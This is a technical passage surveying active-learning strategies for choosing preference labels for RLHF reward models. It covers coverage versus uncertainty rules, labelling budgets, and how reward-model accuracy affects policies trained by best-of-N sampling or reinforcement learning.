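So a reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.05 on randomly chosen labels could misjudge a policy by up to 0.17 after the change in prompts, even if the responses stayed the same. This bound doesn't require the reward to be linear, but it treats every prompt separately. If a developer split all the labels equally between A and C, $C_{\text{prompt}}$ would be infinite for any use that includes coding questions. A correct linear model would still predict the reward at B with a factor of 2.1, because that reward can be calculated from those at A and C.

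Real reward models probably fall in between, since they carry over some of what they learn from one prompt to another. The more they carry over, the less a developer gains by labelling every kind of prompt. Missing directions can also be harmless. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) notes that no amount of data can identify the true weights if the features don't span the whole space, so it bounds the policy's loss of reward rather than the error in the weights.

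The theory supports spreading labels when the developer expects a shift but can't predict which one. BAL-PM's results are consistent with this, since its saving in labels over random sampling was twice as large on news summaries as on the Reddit posts it was trained on. A developer who knows the future mix of prompts can do better by choosing labels for that mix, as in the last column of the first table, where labels are chosen for the pool's mix.

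### Typical examples first, uncertain ones later

Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, argue that small and large labelling budgets call for opposite strategies. In their model, a share $p$ of the data lies in an easy region and the rest in a hard one. With $m$ labels in a region, the error is $E(m)$ in the easy region and $E(\alpha m)$ in the hard one, where $\alpha$ is small if labels in the hard region reduce error slowly.

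Starting from random sampling, moving a few labels to the easy region reduces the total error if

$$p\,\big|E'(pm)\big|\;>\;\alpha(1-p)\,\big|E'\big(\alpha(1-p)m\big)\big|$$

where $m$ is now the total number of labels. Each side is the benefit of one more label in that region. Hacohen and colleagues illustrate this with $p=0.8$, $\alpha=0.1$ and an error that falls exponentially. If 1,000 labels cut the easy region's error by a factor of $e$, the switch comes at about 4,700 labels. By then the easy region has only 2% of its original error left and the hard region still has 91%. Before that point, a label on something easy does more good, even though the hard region has barely improved.

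Their proof of a switch assumes that the error falls to zero faster than any inverse power of the number of labels. With noisy preference labels, the error usually falls more slowly, as in the $\sqrt{d/n}$ bound above. The assumption is sufficient but not necessary, so reward models may still show a switch, though the theory doesn't predict where.

TypiClust is a selection rule for small budgets. It groups the pool into as many clusters as there will be labels in total, finds the largest clusters without a label, and picks the item in each that lies closest on average to its 20 nearest neighbours. Like k-center, it spreads labels out, but it picks typical items instead of extreme ones. With ten CIFAR-10 photographs chosen by TypiClust and labelled, and a training method that also used the unlabelled ones, a classifier reached 93.2% accuracy, 39 points more than with random selection. In ordinary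 supervised training with small budgets, uncertainty rules, k-center and BADGE all did about as well as random selection or worse.

Hacohen and colleagues tested whether uncertainty rules fail with few labels only because the model can't yet estimate its uncertainty. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-10 and used its more reliable uncertainty estimates to choose examples for a new network. Choosing the uncertain ones still worked badly at small budgets. They also found that picking a random item from each cluster, or the most typical items without clustering, did much worse than TypiClust, so both spreading the labels across clusters and choosing typical items within them helped.

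### One rule for every budget

*How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) describes SelectAL, a test that helps developers decide when to change strategy. It compares selecting typical or atypical examples with random selection to determine whether the current budget is small or large. Bae and colleagues report that they got inconsistent results when they tried to reproduce it. The test also requires retraining the model many times.

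Uncertainty Herding shifts gradually from coverage to uncertainty as labels accumulate. It rescales the model's probabilities to match its accuracy on held-out labels. With few labels, this makes the model's predictions almost equally uncertain for every item, so coverage determines which items are chosen. It also sets the kernel width to the smallest distance between any two labelled items. This distance shrinks as labels are added, so uncertainty increasingly determines the choice.

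The table shows the average gain over random sampling, in percentage points of accuracy. The margin rule picks items whose two most likely classes have similar probabilities. The ImageNet results come from a small network trained on fixed, pretrained features, similar to how Shen and colleagues trained their reward models.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, low | CIFAR-10, middle | CIFAR-10, high | ImageNet, low | ImageNet, high |
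|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −0.4 | −0.1 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| BADGE | −0.5 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| k-center | −2.7 | −13 | −10 | −6.6 | −12 |
| MaxHerding | 5.0 | 6.2 | 0.1 | 10.6 | −1.2 |
| Uncertainty Herding | 5.5 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 11.2 | 2.0 |

MaxHerding, which uses coverage alone, is excellent with few labels but slightly worse than random sampling on ImageNet with many. Uncertainty Herding has the best result in every column of the table. But Bae and colleagues sorted the budgets into low, middle and high by hand, and they describe these categories partly by which kind of rule wins in each. The table is therefore better evidence that the best kind of rule changes with budget than of the budget at which it changes.

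In these results, k-center is far behind at every budget, which is hard to reconcile with the theory behind it. Yehuda and colleagues argue that k-center suits large budgets, and in their own test it beat random sampling at the largest one.

Uncertainty Herding would need some changes for preference data. Many pools contain several response pairs for the same prompt. If a developer measures distance on prompts alone, labeling two pairs from the same prompt sets the kernel width to zero, and the method becomes plain uncertainty sampling even with few labels. Near-identical template prompts in the starting set would have almost the same effect. A developer could avoid this by using a low percentile of the distances instead of the smallest one, but would then have to choose the percentile.

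### Are reward-model budgets small or large?

Hacohen and colleagues mostly tested between one and ten labels per class in each round. Labels per class seems the wrong measure of budget size for preference data, because preference labels have only two classes however many kinds of judgement the reward model has to learn. By that measure, even 100 labels would be a large budget.

Budget size looks very different when the number of labels, $n$, is compared with the number of features, $d$. With 10,000 labels, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.08 for a model with 64 features and 0.64 for one with 4,096. The larger model would need 640,000 labels to reach 0.08. By this measure, most experiments on choosing preference labels have small budgets.

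Pretraining makes that count too pessimistic. A few directions in a good language model's features may already capture most of what people care about, so the reward model only needs to learn how to weight them. In image classification, Bae and colleagues note that with strong pretrained features, training on actively chosen labels can match ordinary training on about ten times as many. Noise has the opposite effect, since it may take several labels to settle a preference but only one to identify a cat in a photograph.

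The best direct evidence is Zhao and Jun's experiment, where D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while choosing near-ties started slowly and caught up. This roughly matches the switch expected from the image studies, although D-optimal design spreads labels without favouring typical examples. Gleave and Irving's uncertainty rules did no better than random sampling with up to 4,096 labels. That also fits the pattern, but noisy labels and a poor ensemble could explain it equally well.

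A few thousand labels on varied user prompts therefore probably still count as a small budget, and hundreds of thousands as a large one. But the same budget can be large for some subjects and small for others. A developer with 50,000 labels may have thousands on everyday coding questions, where only difficult comparisons are still informative, and three on Icelandic tax law, where a typical question would be more useful than an unusual one. Switching from typical to difficult prompts at the same time for the whole pool would suit neither subject.

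### From an accurate reward model to a good policy

Most of these comparisons measure just the reward model's accuracy, which matters to users only if it leads to better responses. A flaw that barely lowers accuracy can still have a large effect on a policy. Suppose 1% of a language model's responses are bad but the reward model mistakes them for excellent ones, and it ranks all the other responses perfectly. If a test compares random pairs of responses, only about 2% of the pairs contain exactly one bad response, so the reward model still scores about 98%.

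Best-of-N sampling finds the flaw more often as N grows. With 16 responses, it picks a bad one 15% of the time, and with 256 it does so 92% of the time. Reinforcement learning can go further because it changes how often the policy produces such responses. Liu, Shi and Sun give the formula for the best policy under the usual penalty for drifting from the original model:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

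Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the other responses all have about the same score. If the bad responses score $2\tau$ higher, their share rises from 1% to 7%, and if they score $5\tau$ higher, it rises to 60%. A developer can therefore limit the damage with a stronger penalty, but the trained model then learns less from the reward model's correct scores.

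The coefficient $C_{\text{policy}}$ shows the same contrast. If the labelled responses came from the original model and no two have the same score, best-of-N sampling gives a coefficient of $N/\sqrt{2N-1}$, which is 2.9 for $N=16$. A policy that learns to always give a response the original model gave once in 10,000 attempts has a coefficient of 100. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound would then guarantee nothing even for a very accurate reward model.

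This may be partly why Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores predicted best-of-16 results well but PPO results poorly. Another reason was a mismatch between the base models of the reward model and the policy, which a better rule for selecting prompts wouldn't fix.

The penalty also affects which responses the labels have to cover. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives a guarantee for penalized training under the Bradley-Terry model. The number of labels it requires depends on how well they cover the original model's responses, with poorer coverage requiring more labels. It doesn't depend on how well they cover the unknown best policy's responses, because the penalty keeps that policy close to the original model. But the number also grows exponentially with $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty, so the guarantee is useless in practice when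 the penalty is weak.

There is little evidence from language models trained with these reward models. Zhao and Jun went one step beyond measuring accuracy with a best-of-eight test. The selection rule that gave the most accurate reward model also did best on this test, though not always by a clear margin. The responses came from a newer language model, Qwen2.5, so this was also a mild test on unfamiliar responses. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's performance affects the language model trained with it. Results from DPO, such as Oh and colleagues' finding that random sampling is hard to beat, can't answer this question, since the best rule for DPO gave the worst reward model in experiments by Melikidze and colleagues.

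For a developer who plans to use reinforcement learning, choosing prompts well at the start solves only part of the problem, because the responses that matter most are ones the policy has yet to produce. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes learners limited to the coverage of a fixed dataset from those that can create their own coverage by collecting new data. For a reward model, collecting new data means having annotators label the current policy's responses as training proceeds. Tang and colleagues also recommend labelling data closer to what the policy produces, but they derive no rule for how many labels to reserve for this.

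None of the language-model studies comparing selection rules for reward models seems to have gone on to train policies with reinforcement learning. The closest test is in *B-Pref*, where uncertainty sampling beat k-center and random sampling on a simulated walking robot.
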